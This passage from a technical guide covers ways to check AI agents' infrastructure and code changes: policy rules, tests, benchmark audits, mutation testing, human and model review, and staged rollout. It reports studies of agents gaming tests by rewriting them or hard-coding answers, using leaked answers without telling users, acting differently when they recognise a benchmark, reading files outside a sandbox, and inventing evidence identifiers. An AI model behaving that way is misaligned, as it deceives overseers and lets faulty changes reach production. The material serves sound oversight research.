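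The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better. The empty account also made some errors more likely and others less likely. The most common error, 14.7% of the total, was a template that required a value nobody had supplied, often the name of an existing network. In a company's own account, the network would usually exist and an agent could look it up. But a company's account also has existing objects that new ones can conflict with, and its quotas may be partly used.

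### Tools without a preview

Many of the tools an agent calls have no dry run. The operator can instead test the change outside production, as Zhang and colleagues did in a spare account. They chose CloudFormation partly because it can delete, in one step, everything a template created. A failed Terraform run can leave half-built objects that someone has to remove by hand.

Databases can stage a write inside a transaction. A program starts a transaction, runs the agent's update, counts the rows that changed and then cancels the transaction. If the agent expected to correct 12 orders and the count is 40,000, the update is wrong. This tests the update on real data, but the open transaction can block other users, and cancelling it doesn't recall an email that the update triggered. For large repairs, it is safer to use a separate branch of the data.

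If a system can't store a change as a draft, the operator can wrap the agent's tool in code that records each call and returns a made-up reply instead of running it. This works well for a single step, such as sending a message, but badly for a long task, because the agent bases its later steps on replies the real system might never have returned.

### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing an organisation's rules as a program that checks every proposed change automatically. The program reads the saved plan in machine-readable form and blocks the change if it breaks a rule. For the firewall request, the rules might be:

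```
Reject the plan if it
   deletes or replaces a database
   opens a database port to more than 256 addresses
   changes more than five objects
```

The first rule has to mention replacement because Terraform replaces an object by destroying it and creating a new one, so replacing a database can leave it empty. The third rule would stop a plan based on a missing state file. If a rule depends on a value that is still unknown, the program should reject the plan because it can't check whether the plan complies.

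Version A passes all three rules, and the second rule stops version B. Version C also passes, because its permit line covers only 256 addresses and the rule doesn't check the deny line above it. Such rules are quick to write and give the same result every time, but most check only one object at a time. Detecting the problem in version C requires a verifier or a trial connection.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the templates that had deployed through Checkov, an open-source collection of security rules. On average, the templates passed 75.3% of the checks, but only 8.4% of the templates covered by at least one rule passed every check. The two figures are compatible. If each check independently had a 75.3% chance of passing, a template with nine checks would pass them all about 8% of the time.

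An operator who made every Checkov rule compulsory would therefore have blocked nearly all of these templates, and engineers would soon have granted exceptions. It is more practical to begin by enforcing a few rules that nobody should break, such as the ban on deleting databases, and to treat the rest as warnings. The operator can also compare the results before and after a change and block only new violations, so that an agent asked to open one port doesn't have to repair every old fault in the file. HashiCorp still recommends that a person review any plan that could destroy something, unless the organisation can tolerate the downtime.

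## Testing what the agent wrote

Unlike a policy check, which only inspects a proposed change, a test runs it. The tester applies the change somewhere safe, gives the system an input and compares the output with the expected result. Testing can expose faults that don't appear in any plan or diff, but only for the inputs tested.

### Two kinds of test

Fail-to-pass tests fail before a change and pass after it, which shows that the change does what someone requested. Pass-to-pass tests, usually called regression tests, pass both before and after, which shows that the change hasn't broken something that worked. A change needs both kinds. SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, uses both to grade models. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model receives the code and the bug report and writes a patch (a proposed edit), and the benchmark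 then runs the tests on the patched code.

In the firewall example, the fail-to-pass test is a connection from the reporting service at 10.20.4.10 to port 5432 on the database. The operator should run it both before and after the change. If it succeeds before the change, some other rule already lets the service in, so a later success is no evidence that the new rule works. The regression tests check that the database's existing users can still connect and that the firewalls still refuse everyone else, such as a neighbouring service at 10.20.5.1.

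| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting service at 10.20.4.10 can connect | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The neighbouring service at 10.20.5.1 cannot connect | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Only the refusal test catches version B. It connects from 10.20.5.1, which is in every larger address block that contains 10.20.4.0/24, so it catches a /23 as well as a /16. A test from 10.20.9.1 would catch the /16 but miss a /23, a /22 or a /21.

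Regression tests are easier to list than to run. *DEIA* (2026), which presents a system that repairs crashes in mobile apps, listed 58 checks of existing behaviour but ran only two. It acknowledges that it hasn't established whether the repairs preserve behaviour in general.

A pipeline should count a test that didn't run as a failure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which audits 33 studies, recommends keeping the result of every test so that a skipped test can't be mistaken for a successful one. In one study it cites, researchers corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. That correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality.

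### Wrong fixes that passed

Several groups have re-examined SWE-bench patches that counted as correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early review of 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all the tests written by the projects' developers, instead of the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 were wrong. After generating more tests and manually checking a sample, the researchers estimated that 11% were wrong.

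The largest of these audits, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more failures. It ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. One task required converting a database password to text before handing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47. Another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

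The estimates have risen at least partly because the tests have become more demanding. Some rejections may also be mistaken. Yu and colleagues had to correct the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the first version required details of the original developers' fix.

These figures give a rough estimate of the original tests' miss rate, the share of wrong patches they let through. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, 3,959 of which failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong and the stronger tests found every remaining error, there were 6,143 wrong patches. The original tests let through 2,184 of them, or about 36%. The projects' own developers wrote those tests, so an operator shouldn't assume that an ordinary test suite does much better.

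Patches that pass the tests may also be unfit to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The agents had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

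Tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because their tests required something that the task description didn't mention. It flagged 13% of the tasks expected to take a person under 15 minutes, but 58% of those expected to take over an hour.

Newer benchmarks have the same problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some of its tests require details that the tasks don't state, and others are so weak that incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but has since withdrawn the recommendation.

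### When the agent sees, writes or edits the tests

An agent that can see the tests may work towards passing them instead of doing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, but not a hidden set that combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test did both in one query.

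Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models and larger for bigger programs. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers instead of a compiler.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that code may pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an ordinary mistake that the visible tests missed, not necessarily because the agent cheated. Zhao and colleagues are therefore too broad in calling the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task. The operator should reject the change whether the cause is a mistake or cheating, but the remedies differ. Better tests catch ordinary mistakes, while preventing cheating also requires limiting the agent's access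 to the tests.

If an agent misunderstands a task, the tests it writes are likely to contain the same misunderstanding, and so are any requirements it writes. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 bug-fixing tasks in which another tool used a model to generate the tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

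The two models then revised their patches using the generated tests. More patches passed those tests, and the number that passed both sets of tests rose from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But among the patches that passed the generated tests, the share that failed the other set also rose, to 25.5% for Claude and 36% for GPT-4o, so passing the generated tests became slightly weaker evidence that a patch was right.

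Generated tests are better at showing that a bug exists than at distinguishing correct fixes from wrong ones. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, the best configuration wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix in 59% of 619 tasks. The tests also accepted every correct patch in a sample and rejected every wrong one in only 9% of the tasks.

An agent that can edit the tests can change them so that its code passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed a single expected result. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test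 input or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

### Test gaming by current models

The newest models game tests less often, though none has stopped. *EvilGenie* (late 2025) found gaming in all three commercial coding agents it tested, and far more on ambiguous problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, puts that model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems at 37.5%, or 20% when the prompt told it not to cheat, both lower than the rates of earlier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, but it still sometimes used answers that had leaked into its coding environment and didn't tell the user.

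The lowest recent figures may partly reflect models recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in environments that offered an obvious shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when a sentence in the prompt identified the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate in a benchmark is a poor guide to how a model will behave in an operator's pipeline.

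OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model never went beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. This evaluation measured whether a model stays within its permissions, not whether it games tests.

### Independent and hidden tests

As with requirements, someone other than the agent should write the tests before it starts work, and the pipeline should run them from a copy that the agent can't change. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer edit them, but could still cheat by writing code for particular test inputs. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks.

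An operator can combine the two approaches by giving the agent the connection test and hiding the refusal test until the end. The hidden test should check only what the requirement states, or it may reject good changes. Wu and colleagues note that even a bare "pass" or "fail" influences the next version once the agent uses it, so after a few rounds the operator needs fresh tests, such as refusal tests that use different addresses.

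Giving the agent a legitimate way to stop also helps. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by reporting that it needed a person. On tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An operator can add this option with little effort, provided that someone answers the reports.

### Random inputs checked against a rule

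In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for every input, and software generates many inputs at random to look for one that breaks it. When it finds one, it usually simplifies the input to make the fault easier to see. For the firewall request, the rule is:

```
A source address can connect to the orders database
exactly when it belongs to a subnet on the approved list.
```

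The choice of inputs largely determines whether the test works. Version B wrongly admits 65,280 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so 1,000 random addresses would have only a 1.5% chance of including one. A single random address starting with 10.20 would almost certainly be one of them. A good generator concentrates on addresses near the approved subnets and on the boundaries of existing rules. A verifier such as Batfish doesn't have this problem because it covers every packet, but property-based tests can run on the real firewall software and on programs that no verifier can model.

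Idempotence is a useful property to test in a script that an agent has written. The tester generates random starting configurations, runs the script once on one copy and twice on another, and checks that the results match. This would expose a script that inserts a second copy of the permit rule.

Even a general rule can catch many faults. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks only whether a patched program crashes or misuses memory. It rejected 321 of 427 incorrect patches that had passed their original tests. However, the programs in that study were prone to such faults, and the rule wouldn't catch version B, which has neither fault but applies to the wrong machines.

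### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. The tester makes copies of the change, plants one small fault in each, and counts how many of these faulty copies, called mutants, the tests catch:

mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can catch it. The table shows seven mutants of version A, first with the connection test alone and then with four more tests.

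| Planted fault | Connection test alone | Test that catches it in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Permit line moved below the deny line (version C) | Caught | 10.20.4.10 can connect |
| Port changed to 5433 | Caught | 10.20.4.10 can connect |
| Source widened to 10.20.0.0/16 (version B) | Missed | 10.20.5.1 cannot connect |
| Source narrowed to 10.20.4.0/25 | Missed | 10.20.4.200 can connect |
| All ports on the database server permitted | Missed | 10.20.4.10 cannot connect to port 22 |
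| Destination widened to 10.30.1.0/24 | Missed | 10.20.4.10 cannot connect to 10.30.1.11 |
| Deny line deleted | Equivalent | None |

Deleting the deny line has no effect because every list ends with an implicit deny. That leaves six mutants that a test could catch. The connection test alone catches two of them, for a score of 33%. Adding the refusal test from 10.20.5.1 raises the score to 50%, and the other three tests bring it to 100%.

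Mutation testing also exposes tests that can't fail. If no program is listening on port 5432 at 10.30.1.11, a connection there will fail whatever the firewall does. The last refusal test would pass even on its own mutant, and the tester would then know to start a program there. A perfect score shows only that the tests catch the faults somebody planted. For example, none of the five tests would fail if an additional rule let in 10.20.9.0/24.

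Yu and colleagues found that adding tests aimed at planted faults improved model-written tests much more than adding tests to increase coverage. Coverage measures which lines of a program the tests run. The first set of tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at planted faults raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result, which would explain the difference.

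Those researchers planted faults in a fix they knew to be correct. An operator usually has only the agent's proposal, but can still plant faults in it to find the parts that no test covers.

### Comparing old and new behaviour

Differential testing runs two versions of a system on the same inputs and lists where their results differ. An operator would compare the system before and after the agent's change, then check that the request called for every difference. Nobody has to write the expected results. For the firewall request, this gives the same kind of effect diff as a verifier, but the diff comes from real connection attempts and covers only the addresses tried.

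The published studies mostly compare a patch with the developers' fix. In an audit of 877 SWE-bench patches, differential tests flagged 260, of which 215 had passed the developers' full set of tests. The researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, which is usually a sign that the requirement doesn't specify what should happen.

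Results were clearer in an older study described by Wu and colleagues, where randomly generated tests exposed 274 of 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. The tests also flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of these were actually wrong and the other six were false alarms. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate a change, but an operator who rejected every change that raised one would lose some good changes.

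Using the old version as the standard also means treating its faults as correct. In the earlier example, a differential test would report a regression if a change removed the contractor's mistaken access. Some differences are noise, such as timestamps or the order of records. Comparing two runs of the old version beforehand shows which differences to ignore.

### Where to run the tests

Every test environment leaves out something the live system has, and research on agents depends heavily on such environments. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from sustained operation was more limited.

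A **sandbox** is an isolated environment, often a container or virtual machine, that holds only what a task needs. It suits tests of a single script or program, but it has no real users, load or neighbouring systems. Its isolation also needs checking. Anthropic's September report describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.1 could send code to a compiler outside its sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to read files it shouldn't have been able to access. Information can also leak into a sandbox. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied the fixes from the projects' histories.

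**Copies of production.** A copy, often called a staging environment, runs the same software and settings as the live system, usually on fewer machines and with less data. A database change that blocks a table for a second on a copy with 10,000 rows may block it for hours on a live system with a billion. The copy needs its own passwords and stand-ins for outside services, or a test may send real emails and charge real cards.

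**Network digital twins.** A digital twin is a software replica of a network, built from the network's current configurations. It can run the manufacturers' own router software, as Krentsel and colleagues propose. An operator could load version A onto 40 emulated firewalls and make the test connections there. Each connection takes only one path, so the operator has to disable links to force traffic through each firewall in turn. A twin can't reproduce faults in the physical equipment or the full volume of traffic, and the operator has to guess how outside networks will behave.

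**Replay of recorded traffic.** The operator records requests to the live system and sends them to the changed version in a test environment. This gives differential tests realistic inputs, including odd ones nobody would think to write. The recordings may contain personal data. The test environment also has to start from the same data as the live system did, because a request to cancel an order fails if the order doesn't exist. Replay covers only what happened during the recording. If no machine at the other 65,280 addresses tried to reach the database in that time, version B would pass the replay.

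## Review by people and by other models

Reviewers can raise questions that no one thought to write a test for, such as why a single reporting service needs 65,536 addresses, but only if the material they review shows that number.

### What a reviewer should receive

Suppose the agent proposes version B of the firewall rule and attaches a summary: "Allows the reporting service to reach the orders database. Connection test passed." Both sentences are true, and someone who reads only the summary has no reason to object. A full review package for the same change would look like this:

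| Item | Contents for version B |
|---|---|
| Request | Let the reporting service reach the orders database |
| Diff | One new line on each of 40 firewalls; 65,536 addresses gain access |
| Preconditions | The rule lists have not changed since the agent read them |
| Completed checks | Connection test from 10.20.4.10 passed; refusal test from 10.20.5.1 did not run |
| Rollout plan | One firewall first, then the other 39 |
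| Undo steps | Reinstall the saved rule lists |
| Evidence | An old network plan that assigns 10.20.0.0/16 to reporting |

A reviewer can find an error in the diff and use the evidence to explain it. Bilal and colleagues treat the record of an agent's tool calls as an output in its own right, so that a reviewer can judge whether the evidence justifies the action.

Ordinary software should assemble everything in the package except the agent's reasons. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney in which agents look for faults in streaming recommendations and propose code changes. In an early run, a model filled the evidence fields with 904 invented session identifiers and attached real collection names, which made them look plausible. Software now removes any identifier that doesn't appear in the input. The engineers came to trust findings because they could check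 them, and the model's prose mattered much less.

Many agent products show far less than this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

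Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, an agent might connect the reporting subnet to the database on Monday and the guest wireless network to the reporting subnet on Tuesday. Each change looks harmless to a reviewer who can't see the other, but together they could connect the guest network to the database.

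### How people review agents' changes

Researchers know much more about how people review agents' changes than about how many faults reviewers find. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the closest controlled evidence, an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept revisions to a piece of code. Labelling a revision as written by AI had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Keeping changes small therefore looks more useful than marking them as AI-written.

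People say they review AI-written changes more strictly, but they may not do so in practice. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block a human-written one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites another in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests. A reviewer who relies on passing tests adds little to them, and would approve version B whenever the refusal test was missing.

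Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub. Most had no recorded review. Of those that did, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only human reviewers. In a comparison of agents and people in the same repositories, 8% of reviewed agent requests had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of reviewed human requests. Of the human comments on agents' requests, 26% were instructions to an agent, such as "fix the formatting", compared with under 2% on human requests. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "looks good to me", so a count of human comments overstates how closely anyone examined the code.

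The evidence is mixed on whether AI-generated code takes longer to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average, possibly because they cover narrower tasks.

Help from AI can shorten or lengthen a review. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average review time by 23%. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers who were shown AI-written patches took 5.5% longer, because they felt obliged to check the patches too. Time saved is also a poor measure of success. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer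 finished sooner, but let wrong figures through, after being told that the drafter was more reliable than the drafter really was.

Whether people review a change seems to depend more on how much its contributor submits than on whether AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source repositories for AI research. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused it. For "fleet operators", a heavily automated group, the review rate was below 30%.

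Lighter review doesn't necessarily let more faults through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within seven days of making an AI-labelled change than of making other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were busier in general, not just with repairs. The study couldn't establish whether the fixes concerned the same code, and it describes the result as suggestive.

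### Approval fatigue

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. A reviewer who has approved 300 routine actions is likely to approve the next one without reading it, but could study each request if there were only five.

Suppose that five of 300 changes are dangerous. A reviewer who sees only those five catches 90% of them, or 4.5 on average, and a tired reviewer who sees all 300 catches 40%, or two. These catch rates are invented, but if they held, software that selects changes for review could miss more than half of the dangerous ones and the reviewer would still catch as many as by reviewing all 300.

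*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. Such reports can't show how often approval prompts prevented damage.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. They may be replacing review before each action with interruption during the work. Interrupting works for a long coding session, but a faulty firewall rule can take effect before anyone reacts. The document also warns of attacks that deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

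### How many faults a second model finds

Many teams now have a second model review each change. Several studies from 2026 measured how well this works, using different kinds of fault.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches to review. All had passed their original tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could run code and write their own tests. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product has a model review every change.

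In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and checked whether AI reviewers would have noticed the bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) built 1,800 review tasks around bugs that people had found before or after merging. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 15 review tools between February and April. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted defects in scientific code and added defect-free changes as controls.

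| Study | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 22–55% of wrong patches | 6–20% of correct patches rejected |
| Pereira and colleagues | 33% for the best systems | Not measured as rejections |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Best model: 80% of bugs found before merging, 64% of those found after | Not reported with these rates |
| *CodeReviewBench* | 36% (median tool) | 37% of comments (median tool) |
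| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline* | 66–98% of planted defects | 0–58% of sound changes rejected |

Much of the difference in results comes from the choice of faults. Careful reading can reveal a bug that a human reviewer noticed before merging, and planted defects may be more obvious than natural ones. Shen and colleagues chose patches that had already passed a set of tests, so their faults were among the hardest to find. Pereira and colleagues also tested older models, such as GPT-5.2.

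Shen and colleagues' standard may have been too strict. For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have called for the behaviour that the failing test checked, so some of the reviewers' apparent misses could be reasonable approvals.

Claude Opus 5.5 caught more wrong patches when it thought more. At high effort, it caught 13 that it had accepted at low effort, and missed one that it had caught at low effort. Medium effort did nearly as well, at about nine cents a review. Whenever a model answered without any thinking, it approved the patch.

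A reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues' judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google tool, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

The value of a rejection also depends on how often the agent is wrong. At medium effort, Opus rejected 53% of wrong patches and 6% of correct ones. If 100 of an agent's 600 changes were wrong, the reviewer would reject about 53 wrong changes and 29 correct ones, so most of its rejections would be justified. The share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. If only six of the 600 changes were wrong, the same reviewer would reject three wrong changes and 34 correct ones, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

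### Why reviewers share the author's mistakes

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both miss the same faults. If each misses a share m of wrong changes and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 47% of wrong changes (m = 0.47), two independent reviewers would together miss 22%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 35%, and at a correlation of 1 they would miss 47%, the same as a single reviewer. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, and it never changed its verdict.

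Shared training is one cause. Given only the text of a bug report, Opus reproduced about two-thirds of the lines in the official fix that it couldn't have copied from the report. In reviews where its memory of the fix seemed to matter, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Perhaps it accepted them because they resembled a fix it remembered, although those patches may have been harder to judge.

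Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if both were among the more accurate models. That study used mostly multiple-choice questions, but the same pattern appears in programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests independently, they should share one failure on average. The programs in the study shared far more failures than chance would predict, even when different models wrote them. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given.

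An ambiguous request can mislead every model at once. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people wrote the same missile-defence program. They ran 48 agent-written versions on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance, and many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

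These two studies tested writing code, not reviewing it, but a reviewer that misreads a request the same way the author did will probably approve the result. Sharing the author's context, such as the old network plan, has the same effect, so the operator should give the reviewer the current inventory and let it do its own search.

### A different model, a fresh context or tools

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. A fresh session of the same model was not significantly better at finding them than the session that wrote the work. GPT-5.4, from a different company, was not significantly better than the fresh session. But GPT-5.4 and the fresh session found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors in total, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Opus sessions. Two reviews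 by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer rather than from the difference between models. The evidence is also weak because the same-model records contain no raw output, and Song had to exclude one run that might have been edited.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the outcome depends on who reviews whom. On 116 programming problems, the reviewer read a draft and submitted a final version without running any code. The table shows the share of problems solved:

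| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. A weaker reviewer gained no advantage from being a different model from the one that wrote the programs. An operator can limit the damage from bad edits by letting the reviewer comment but not edit, or by rerunning every check after an edit.

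None of these experiments isolates the effect of tools. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers that run code and reviewers that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together. Their own reviewers could run code, but even in the best case they accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. For the firewall change, a reviewer could use Batfish to find that 10.20.5.1 can reach the database, a result that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

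The reviewer should also see the request and the change before reading the author's explanation. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes cases in which review agents trusted misleading descriptions or code comments. A description such as "permits the reporting subnet only" could also mislead a reviewer of version B.

### AWS's release-readiness review

AWS's *It passed every check and still broke production* describes a commercial reviewer that combines several of these methods. When someone opens a pull request, the reviewer builds and runs the change in an isolated environment, checks dependencies between repositories, and compares the change with standards the team has written in plain English. It then recommends "BLOCK", "Proceed with Caution" or "Safe to Release", and comments on the relevant lines. The team can configure its repository so that a blocking finding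 prevents the merge.

In the main example, a change replaces an approved operating-system image with a release candidate. The code is valid and its tests pass, but the change breaks a written standard.

AWS built the example from several customers' experiences and invented the figures. The article gives no detection rates. In June 2026 the feature was in preview in one region. Its access check covers infrastructure files but not permissions inside a Kubernetes cluster. AWS says the review does not replace tests or human reviewers.

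### The dispute over mandatory approval

Supporters of mandatory approval argue that somebody must answer for each change. At Disney, a named engineer owns every change that ships. Kim and colleagues call this a safety mechanism, because that engineer must deal with any damage. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. People also know things that no file records, such as whether the test machines at 10.20.4.128/25 still exist. Pereira and colleagues conclude from AI reviewers' low detection rates that these reviewers should assist people and not decide what gets merged.

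The opposing argument is that approval becomes a formality at high volume. An engineer with 50 changes to approve in a morning will read few of them closely, so the company can hold someone responsible for each change but has no evidence that anyone checked it. A verifier applies the same checks to the 300th change as to the first. On this view, an hour spent writing a refusal test does more good than an hour of approving changes, because the test will run on every later change.

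The second argument is stronger for routine changes, provided that the automatic checks cover what could go wrong. People still have to write the requirements and maintain the approved list, and no verifier can settle what a change is for if its purpose is unclear. Ownership helps only if the owner has the time and authority to refuse a change. Kim and colleagues' system treats dismissing a proposal as a normal outcome.

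An operator can measure how well its approval step works by planting faulty proposals in the queue and blocking them from reaching production even if they are approved. If reviewers reject all of 30 such proposals, their miss rate on faults of that kind is probably below 10%. If they approve 12, the approval step is catching only about 60% of those faults.

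## Staged rollout

Tests and reviewers let some faulty changes through, so operators also limit how much damage a change can do when it first goes live. In a staged rollout, they release the change to a small part of production and expand the release only while measurements stay normal. If a change breaks every request to a service that handles 100 requests a second, releasing it everywhere causes 6,000 failures in the first minute, while releasing it to 1% of traffic causes about 60.

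A full rollout has four stages, though many changes skip the first:

1. **Shadow running.** The changed version processes real inputs, but nobody uses its results.
2. **Canary.** The changed version serves a small share of real traffic, and software compares it with the old version.
3. **Waves.** The change spreads to larger and larger groups of machines or regions, with a wait after each.
4. **Full release.** The change runs everywhere.

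### Shadow running

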